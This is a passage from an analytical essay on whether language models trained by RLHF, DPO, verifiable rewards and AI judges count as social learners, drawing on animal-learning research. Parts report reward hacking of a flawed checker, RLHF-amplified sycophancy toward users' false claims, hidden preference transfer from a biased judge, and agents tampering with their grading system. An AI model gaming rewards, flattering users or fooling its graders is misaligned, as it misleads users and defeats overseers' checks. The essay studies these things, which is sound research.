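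A scent mark is relevant to social learning because of the information it carries, so it seems reasonable to count the reward model as a product too. It is an unusual product because it keeps producing new judgements after the raters have left, and some of these are wrong. Heyes wrote about animals and did not consider anything like it. If the reward model counts, the policy's learning is social by the influence criterion, even though the policy and the raters never observe each other.

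### How much a comparison can carry

The content criterion requires the policy to acquire information that the raters had, and each comparison can supply at most one bit of it, because the rater chooses between only two answers. A comparison supplies less if its outcome was predictable. When the reward model already gives one answer an 88 per cent chance of winning, the choice carries about 0.53 bits on average.

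A ranking contains less information than its number of comparisons suggests, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. A ranking of nine answers includes 36 comparisons, but there are only 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits. Even if each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts had come with nine answers and one ranking, the rankings would have contained at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. However many answers the policy tries, it cannot get more information about these rankings from the reward model than they contained.

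One bit is also only the most a choice can reveal about the *answers*. Xing points out that if inattentive raters choose at random, each choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss but contains no information about which answer is better. An even split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that people have missed.

Demonstrations can supply much more information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that the information a learner gets from an example text is proportional to the text's length, while the reward for one of the learner's own attempts supplies a roughly fixed amount, however long the attempt. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the whole training run supplied about 320,000 bits.

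A reward carries little information but can change a model a lot. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that this is because the reward's few bits concern only success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting ordinary text has no bearing on a given task. The post adds that this works only for a model that is already close to the rewarded behavior. Six yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 64 acts that a dog already performs, but they would not be nearly enough to describe a new one.

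### Choosing among answers the model could already give

The formula with the penalty has an exact solution, which makes this point more precise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best possible policy as

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled.

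Suppose a child asks why there are tides, and the starting model gives a technical answer with probability 0.9 and a simple one with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the technical answer 0 and the simple one 2, and the penalty weight β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e raised to the answer's score gives 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 for the technical answer and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 for the simple one. Dividing both by their sum, 1.64, gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

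| Policy | Technical | Simple | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best policy | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Always simple | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The best policy still gives the technical answer slightly more often, although raters would prefer the simple one 88 per cent of the time. Always giving the simple answer would earn more reward, but the increase in the penalty would be larger than the increase in reward. Lowering β to 0.5 would raise the simple answer's probability to about 0.86.

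Suppose a third answer, which compares the sea to a blanket, is brilliant, but the starting model gives it with probability zero. Even if its reward were 100, its new probability would still be zero, because zero multiplied by a very large number is zero. Reward of this kind selects among variants that the learner already produces, just as female cowbirds' reactions select among a male's songs.

Copying can teach a model an answer it would never have come up with itself. If a contractor writes out the comparison with a blanket, training on that demonstration makes the model more likely to give that answer. InstructGPT learned in both ways, first by imitating the contractors' answers and then by selection among its own.

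The zero in the example is an idealization. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, note that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. But the model can learn only from answers it tries. An answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not turn up in a few million attempts, and if it doesn't, no reward can strengthen it.

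Training can reach rarer answers in steps. Some engineers periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the current policy, so that the penalty measures drift from the newer model. If they did this once in the tides example, the probability of the simple answer would rise from 0.10 to 0.45 and then to 0.86. Skinner got Agnes up the wall in much the same way, by using progressively higher stripes.

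Researchers disagree about how far such training can take a model beyond what it could already do. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with automatically checked answers, but models learn from those rewards in the same way as from rewards based on raters' comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after training, giving each up to thousands of attempts at every question. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised success on a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both versions solved every puzzle. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the starting model had solved at least once.

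*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for an agent that searches for information. After training, the agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with 16. That is good evidence of improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could never have found the answers.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reward depends on the starting model. In experiments with three small language models, some could reliably perform every step of a task but never put the steps together. Reward did not help them, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. These models, at least, had to copy a modest number of worked examples before they began to produce complete solutions, after which selection by reward helped a great deal.

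### The case for calling the policy's learning social

The best argument for calling the policy a social learner is that, like the male cowbird and unlike the dog in the kitchen, it acquires preferences that people hold anyway. A child who wants to know about tides will find a simple answer easier to follow whether or not anyone is paid to rate it. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did.

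The policy's variants also came from other individuals. It could give a simple answer about tides because it had learned to predict text that people had written, and had then imitated the contractors. Reward then selects only some of this socially acquired material.

### The case for trial and error with a socially supplied signal

The opposing argument is that the policy learns by operant conditioning, because the scores its answers receive change what it writes. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the engineers' word "reward" to research on operant conditioning and to Thorndike's law of effect, according to which animals repeat actions that have satisfying results.

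The policy also has no trainer who judges each attempt as it happens. In the basic form of RLHF, engineers finish the reward model before the policy begins to practise, so the score for every possible answer is fixed in advance, much as an experimenter baits a food well before a bird searches it. Engineers can collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training, but the scores stay fixed between updates.

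That argument is convincing against the claim that the policy *interacts* with raters. It is weaker against the claim that the policy learns from what raters produce, because scent marks and recipes are also finished before anyone learns from them. The details best fit the view that the policy learns by trial and error from a signal that carries the raters' judgements. Clicker training also combines trial and error with a person's judgement, but the trainer is present while the animal learns.

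Korbak and colleagues question whether trial and error is essential. The formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence about which answers are good. In the dispute over Greenspoon's murmur, reward and information were rival explanations, but here they lead to the same final probabilities. If the best policy is just the starting model updated on evidence, it might be possible to reach it without trials.

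### Training without trials

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found one and described it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

An answer's reward thus depends on how much more likely the best policy makes it than the starting model did. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z, which is hard to calculate, cancels out. What remains is a formula for people's choices that contains the policy's own probabilities and no separate reward. For each pair of answers, training then reduces

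−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the tides example, people choose the simple answer 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 2. With β at 1, the policy fits these choices exactly when the simple answer has a probability of 0.45 and the technical one 0.55. The result is the same as before, but the policy has not written a single answer during training.

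Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as the usual method in tests on models with up to six billion parameters. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves at least 80 per cent of the final performance for far less money and effort, and says that it dominated work on openly released models in 2024.

DPO can hardly be called trial-and-error learning. The model performs no actions during training, so it can't learn from their consequences, and "operant conditioning" is the wrong name for the process. If the starting model wrote the answers that people compared, that could be said to make a single round of trials. This doesn't hold when developers reuse a public collection of comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues expect them to do, because other models may have written all the answers in it.

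The policy learns directly from records of the raters' choices, as only the reward model did before. This makes the case for social learning simpler, because it no longer depends on whether a reward model is a product of the raters. The policy meets the content criterion in the same way the reward model did. It still fails the mechanism criterion, because the same calculation would work on choices made by a program.

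DPO also blurs the distinction between selecting and copying. In theory, an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, because DPO aims at the same best policy. In practice, the learner no longer has to produce a good answer itself, because the data can include someone else's. When developers don't have the model that wrote the answers, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the learner to imitate the chosen ones, which is plain copying. DPO then shows the learner pairs of another model's answers, one that succeeded and one that failed. Among Heyes's categories, this comes closest to observational learning, as in her joystick experiment with rats.

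## Language models whose reward comes from different sources

Developers can replace people's ratings with scores from a program or another language model and keep the same learning rule. Researchers can therefore test the content criterion by changing only the source of the reward. If a model acquires something its raters had, models trained with different raters should differ in ways that reflect those raters, and a model trained on scores from a program with no tastes should show no such influence.

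### Raters' taste in words

Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and some commentators have blamed the human raters. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this idea in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

The study first compared two versions of Meta's model Llama 3.2. The Base version had only learned to predict text, while the Instruct version had further training that included DPO on people's preferences. Each version was given the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and wrote a continuation. The Base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the Instruct version 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did, and it used 813 of these more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

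Raters may not be the cause, because the Instruct version had also learned to follow instructions and gone through safety training. Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the rating itself. They had Llama write many abstracts from the same keywords and picked 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They left out 21 notorious words, because readers had begun to react against "delve". They recruited 400 people from the Global South, where companies often hire raters. After they discarded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4 per cent of these favoured the abstract with more of the words.

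That preference is slight, but training can magnify it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4 per cent corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.1. The best policy multiplies the preferred text's probability, relative to the other's, by only 1.1 if the penalty weight β is 1, but by about 120 if β is 0.02. A taste too weak for raters to notice could therefore greatly change a model's vocabulary.

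The word "nuanced" fits this explanation badly, though, because it had the largest increase and yet participants seem to have disliked it. They chose the wordier abstract 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained the word and 54.5 per cent otherwise. Juzek and Ward suspect that people noticed the word and were put off by it, as with "delve" in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), their earlier study with 201 participants from India. They may be right, since people had read a lot of chatbot prose by then.

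The participants were also not the people who had rated Llama's answers, so the experiment shows that people like the raters have the taste, but not that Llama got it from its raters. It is also unclear whether the participants have this taste when they read normally. Juzek and Ward consider their age and dialect of English as explanations, but also the task itself, since someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take a scholarly word as a sign of quality. In that case, the model would have acquired a shortcut that raters use at work but might not want in their own reading.

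*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports a later comparison of 34 languages, in which Juzek found that GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24. This would be expected if the model learned the habit from mostly English preference data and carried it into other languages, but a formal style learned from ordinary text could also have this effect.

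### Changing the raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to a direct test by changing only the raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

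Answers from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than answers from models trained on men's ratings. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White people's ratings scored about 5 points higher than models trained on Black people's ratings. Training on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on scores for the other. Another language model scored the answers and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time.

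The raters' judgements had differed in a matching way. Men found the same answers less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black raters found them more emotionally aware. So the models did pick up something specific to their raters, though it may not have been a view about what makes an answer good. A group that rates most answers highly produces fewer sharp contrasts between ratings, so its models may have had less to learn from. People within each group also disagreed widely, so the models can't have acquired an opinion that the whole group shared.

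Training on every rating, including those that disagreed, reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.158 for training on majority verdicts. Part of the advantage may come from having more examples, since several people had rated each answer.

Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know who the raters were. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language in reward models, notes that little is known about the people behind most preference datasets. Researchers can still compare a reward model's opinions with those of the public. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models match several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. These findings are worrying, but a poor match with one group doesn't show whose opinions a model acquired.

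### Tastes that were there before the ratings

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it may keep some of that model's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave them to versions of "Freedom".

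Christian and colleagues then trained reward models with the same data and settings for both starting models. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then held steady. More data shrank it further, and it was small after about 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair that other researchers had trained by a somewhat different method differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Raters can evidently change a reward model's preferences a great deal, but the starting model still influences the result.

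The policy is also shaped by its earlier training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, throughout training. Most of the change in the models' answers came while they were learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. One small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points when its examples came from conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. With a different set of examples, the share rose by one point.

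Training on a standard preference dataset afterwards changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effects minimal, although one of the three methods they compared raised support on the topic of climate change by 27 points. According to them, the effect was generally weak because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so the choice between them carries little information about values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took different sides, training on it could change a model's stance.

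This explanation implies a limit on what raters can pass on. A rater may hold strong views on immigration, but if both answers take the same position, choosing between them conveys none of those views. The content criterion has to apply to what the raters could express, which is much less than they know or believe.

Pretraining may matter still more for moral questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in a model's English answers to moral questions with documents in its training data. Of the matching documents, 96.4 per cent came from pretraining and 2.8 per cent from the later stages that include preference data. I think this is weak evidence that raters have little influence. Pretraining data is far larger, so it will contain most of the matches for almost any phrase. The matches were also concentrated in the model's explanations, not in its final decisions, and a rater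 could change a decision without supplying any of the words.

The learning would still be social under any of these rival explanations, because people wrote most of the text that the models started from. But the information would have come from different people. If a reward model prefers "Freedom" because of its pretraining, that preference came from writers who did not know about the model, and the paid raters' feedback did not remove it.

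### A program that checks the answer

For mathematics and coding, developers can use a program instead of human raters to give the reward. The program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that this method complements ratings but does not replace them, because many qualities of an answer can't be checked automatically.

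Learning from such a program looks asocial, because the model tries something and a fixed procedure gives a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the attempt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in this training, useful patterns of reasoning arise from the model's interaction with its environment, without human feedback. If no person demonstrated or rewarded a particular way of reasoning, it is hard to say that the model got it from a person, except to the extent that pretraining had already made it possible.

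Program-checked reward also leaves out some information that people would have supplied. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) gives the example of repairing faulty code. A model that imitates programmers makes small changes like theirs, but its repairs often don't work. A model rewarded for working code repairs it more reliably, but without regard for whether the result looks like something a person would write, because the reward depends only on correctness.

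People still decide what the program will check. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the usual form of this reward, where each task comes with a reference answer, and somebody has to choose the tasks and obtain the answers. *What Broke & Why* advises making a task checkable if at all possible, and the book's own tasks were chosen partly for that reason. A model trained this way will get better at the tasks its developers could find a way to check.

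The task determines whether this human part counts as information that people had. The sum of two numbers is the same whoever asks for it, so a model that learns to add from a checker is like the bird that finds cream under the foil. But programmers decide what software should do when a customer enters a wrong date, and the tests record their decision. A model that learns from those tests acquires a human choice, even though no person looks at its attempts. Dogs acquired a human choice in the same way from the harness that gave them a treat for sitting.

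A model rewarded by a badly designed test can learn something nobody wanted it to learn. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which the right answer is a string of 12 digits, each 1 or 2, but the checker looks only at the last two. Of the 4,096 possible strings, 1,024 end in the correct pair and earn the reward, but only one is right. Each task also includes a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning, so a model can earn full reward by copying it. A model that does so has learned a fact about the test. The experiment's designers knew about the flaw because they put it there on purpose, but the designers of real tests usually don't know where the flaws are.

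### An AI judge with written principles

Some developers replace the raters with a language model that judges answers by written principles. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People write the principles, a model uses them to revise and compare answers, and the comparisons train a preference model that supplies the reward. Ali and colleagues object that this fixes the values in advance and bypasses human disagreement, which their results suggest is worth keeping.

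The judge's verdicts depend partly on the people who wrote the principles. If they tell the judge to prefer the less harmful answer and the policy becomes less harmful, the policy has acquired something from them. But the principles are short and must cover many cases, and the people who wrote them may never have considered whether a joke about a politician is harmful. The judge decides that from what it learned elsewhere, so its verdict may reflect thousands of other writers, or a quirk of the judge that no person has.

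Such quirks can reach the policy. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a favourite animal, such as the elephant, either by telling it that it loved the animal or by training it to prefer the animal. A student model then wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, which could not include the animal's name. The judge scored each list, but the student saw no text from the judge. After 80 rounds of training, the researchers tested whether the student favoured the judge's animal more than an identical student whose judge preferred a different one.

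Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, animals, type of list and way of creating the judge's preference, and excluded two because the lists were unsuitable. The preference clearly passed to the student in 17 of the remaining 46. In the experiments with syllables, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and in those with numbers they favoured larger or smaller ones. The effects were small, and a fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

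This judge scored lists by the probability it assigned them, not by written principles, so the experiment doesn't show how often using a real constitution would pass on such quirks. It does show that scores alone can pass on a preference unrelated to the task. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports a similar effect when a biased judge only chooses between answers.

An experiment could separate the authors' contribution from the judge's by changing only the principles or only the judge, then comparing the resulting policies. Any difference would come from the authors in the first case and from the judge in the second. The elephant experiments changed only the judge, using two judges that had the same task and differed only in their favourite animal.

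### A learner that counts what people reward

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine an AI agent that must often choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, such as an assistant deciding whether to send somebody a confidential document. They call the agent's learning *socialization* when humans supply the rewards that shape these choices.

Their learner keeps two counts for each situation: how many times the situation has come up (n), and how many of those times people rewarded completing the task (k). In the simplest version, it then completes the task with probability

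(1 + k) / (2 + n)

If the request for the document has come up 100 times and people rewarded sending the document 20 of those times, the assistant sends it with probability 21/102, or about 21 per cent. If they never rewarded sending it, the probability is about 1 per cent. With enough experience, the assistant sends the document as often as people reward sending it.

An individual agent would earn more by always choosing whatever people reward more often. But Brennan and colleagues consider many copies of one agent that all face the same verdict at the same time, and only the copies that made the rewarded choice are copied again. If every copy withholds the document, the first round that rewards sending it eliminates them all. A population that divides 80 to 20 between withholding and sending, in proportion to how often each is rewarded, survives every round and grows fastest in the long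 run, although each member makes the rewarded choice only 68 per cent of the time.

The word "socialization" adds nothing to the formula. They write that the reward frequency "does not say who evaluates the agent or by what criteria". The learner would count rewards from an automatic scorer in the same way, but they would not call that socialization. They therefore classify learning by its source, as the influence criterion does.

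This learner records which choice people rewarded in each round, whether or not it made that choice itself, so it also isn't quite learning by trial and error. It is more like a reward model than a policy. Brennan and colleagues tested how much this difference matters with small neural networks in 144 made-up situations. Some networks learned to predict which choice people would reward, and others learned to repeat their own rewarded choices. After 20,000 rounds, the best predicting network matched how often people rewarded each choice almost exactly, with a mismatch of about 0.001 on the researchers' scale. The networks that repeated rewarded choices had mismatches above 1, because they learned to make the more often rewarded choice nearly every time in each situation.

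The researchers then moved the learners to a sandbox, where a scorer rewarded them for completing the task whether or not they followed the rule. Suppose people have rewarded withholding the document 100 times out of 100. The counting learner needs 100 contrary rewards in the sandbox before it is as likely to send the document as to withhold it, but it is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within 12 encounters. After 1,000 rewards from people, the two figures are 1,000 and 37.

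Whether the networks kept following the rule depended on whether they continued to train on earlier examples. All of them had encountered each situation about 139 times under human rewards. After about 21 encounters with each situation in the sandbox, a predicting network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule only 12 per cent of the time. Predicting networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four encounters. A network can therefore lose what it learned from people almost immediately when the source of reward changes, unless its training preserves it.

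Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that they have proposed a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it. They also acknowledge that their rewards reflect whichever judgements enter the process, which need not represent all humans equally, and that a badly designed environment would socialize an agent into bad conduct just as effectively. They assume that the learner sees accurately what people reward and can't manipulate the people who judge it.

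### Learning about raters

Real raters can be swayed by flattery, and may slightly prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false claim. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model can either agree or correct the user. If the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time and raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, the best policy with β at 0.1 agrees about 65 per cent of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement.

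*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process in two stages. A reward model trained on biased comparisons learns a rule that agreement is good, and the policy then applies the rule more strongly than the raters did. Checking that raters agree with one another may not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias and so agree on wrong judgments.

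It is less clear how strongly real raters favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the difference was often largest when the user deserved agreement. Much of the apparent reward for flattery may therefore be for being right. The data can still contain some pressure to flatter, which varies with the subject and how the ratings were collected.

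A model that agrees with a user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may have learned this false belief from raters who held it and rewarded answers that stated it. Or it may have learned that raters like answers that agree with the user. Having another user say that the wall is *not* visible would distinguish the two. The model will contradict this user if it learned the raters' belief and agree again if it learned to please.

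Heyes's phrase "learning about other agents" fits the model that learned to please. Taken literally, it distinguishes learning about another agent from learning from one. Galef's rats learned from their companions. A flattering model has learned about people, specifically what they reward, which may differ from both what they know and what they want. It can learn this without any idea of a rater, just as a dog can learn that whining at the table brings scraps without understanding why its owner gives in.

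Kendal's wording requires the model to acquire knowledge that the rater had. Flattery doesn't usually meet this requirement, because most raters who prefer agreeable answers are unaware of that preference. But the rater did supply the information, which is all that Heyes required in 2012, and did so unintentionally. By the inadvertence criterion, a model's flattery is therefore a better example of social learning than the helpful habits the rater was trying to reward.

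*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models' preferences differed from people's, especially in favouring jargon and vague statements. A policy that flatters by exploiting such a difference has learned about the reward model's errors rather than about people. Agents can also study a grading program. Brennan and colleagues describe a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. An investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, though the incident doesn't show how they had come to behave this way.
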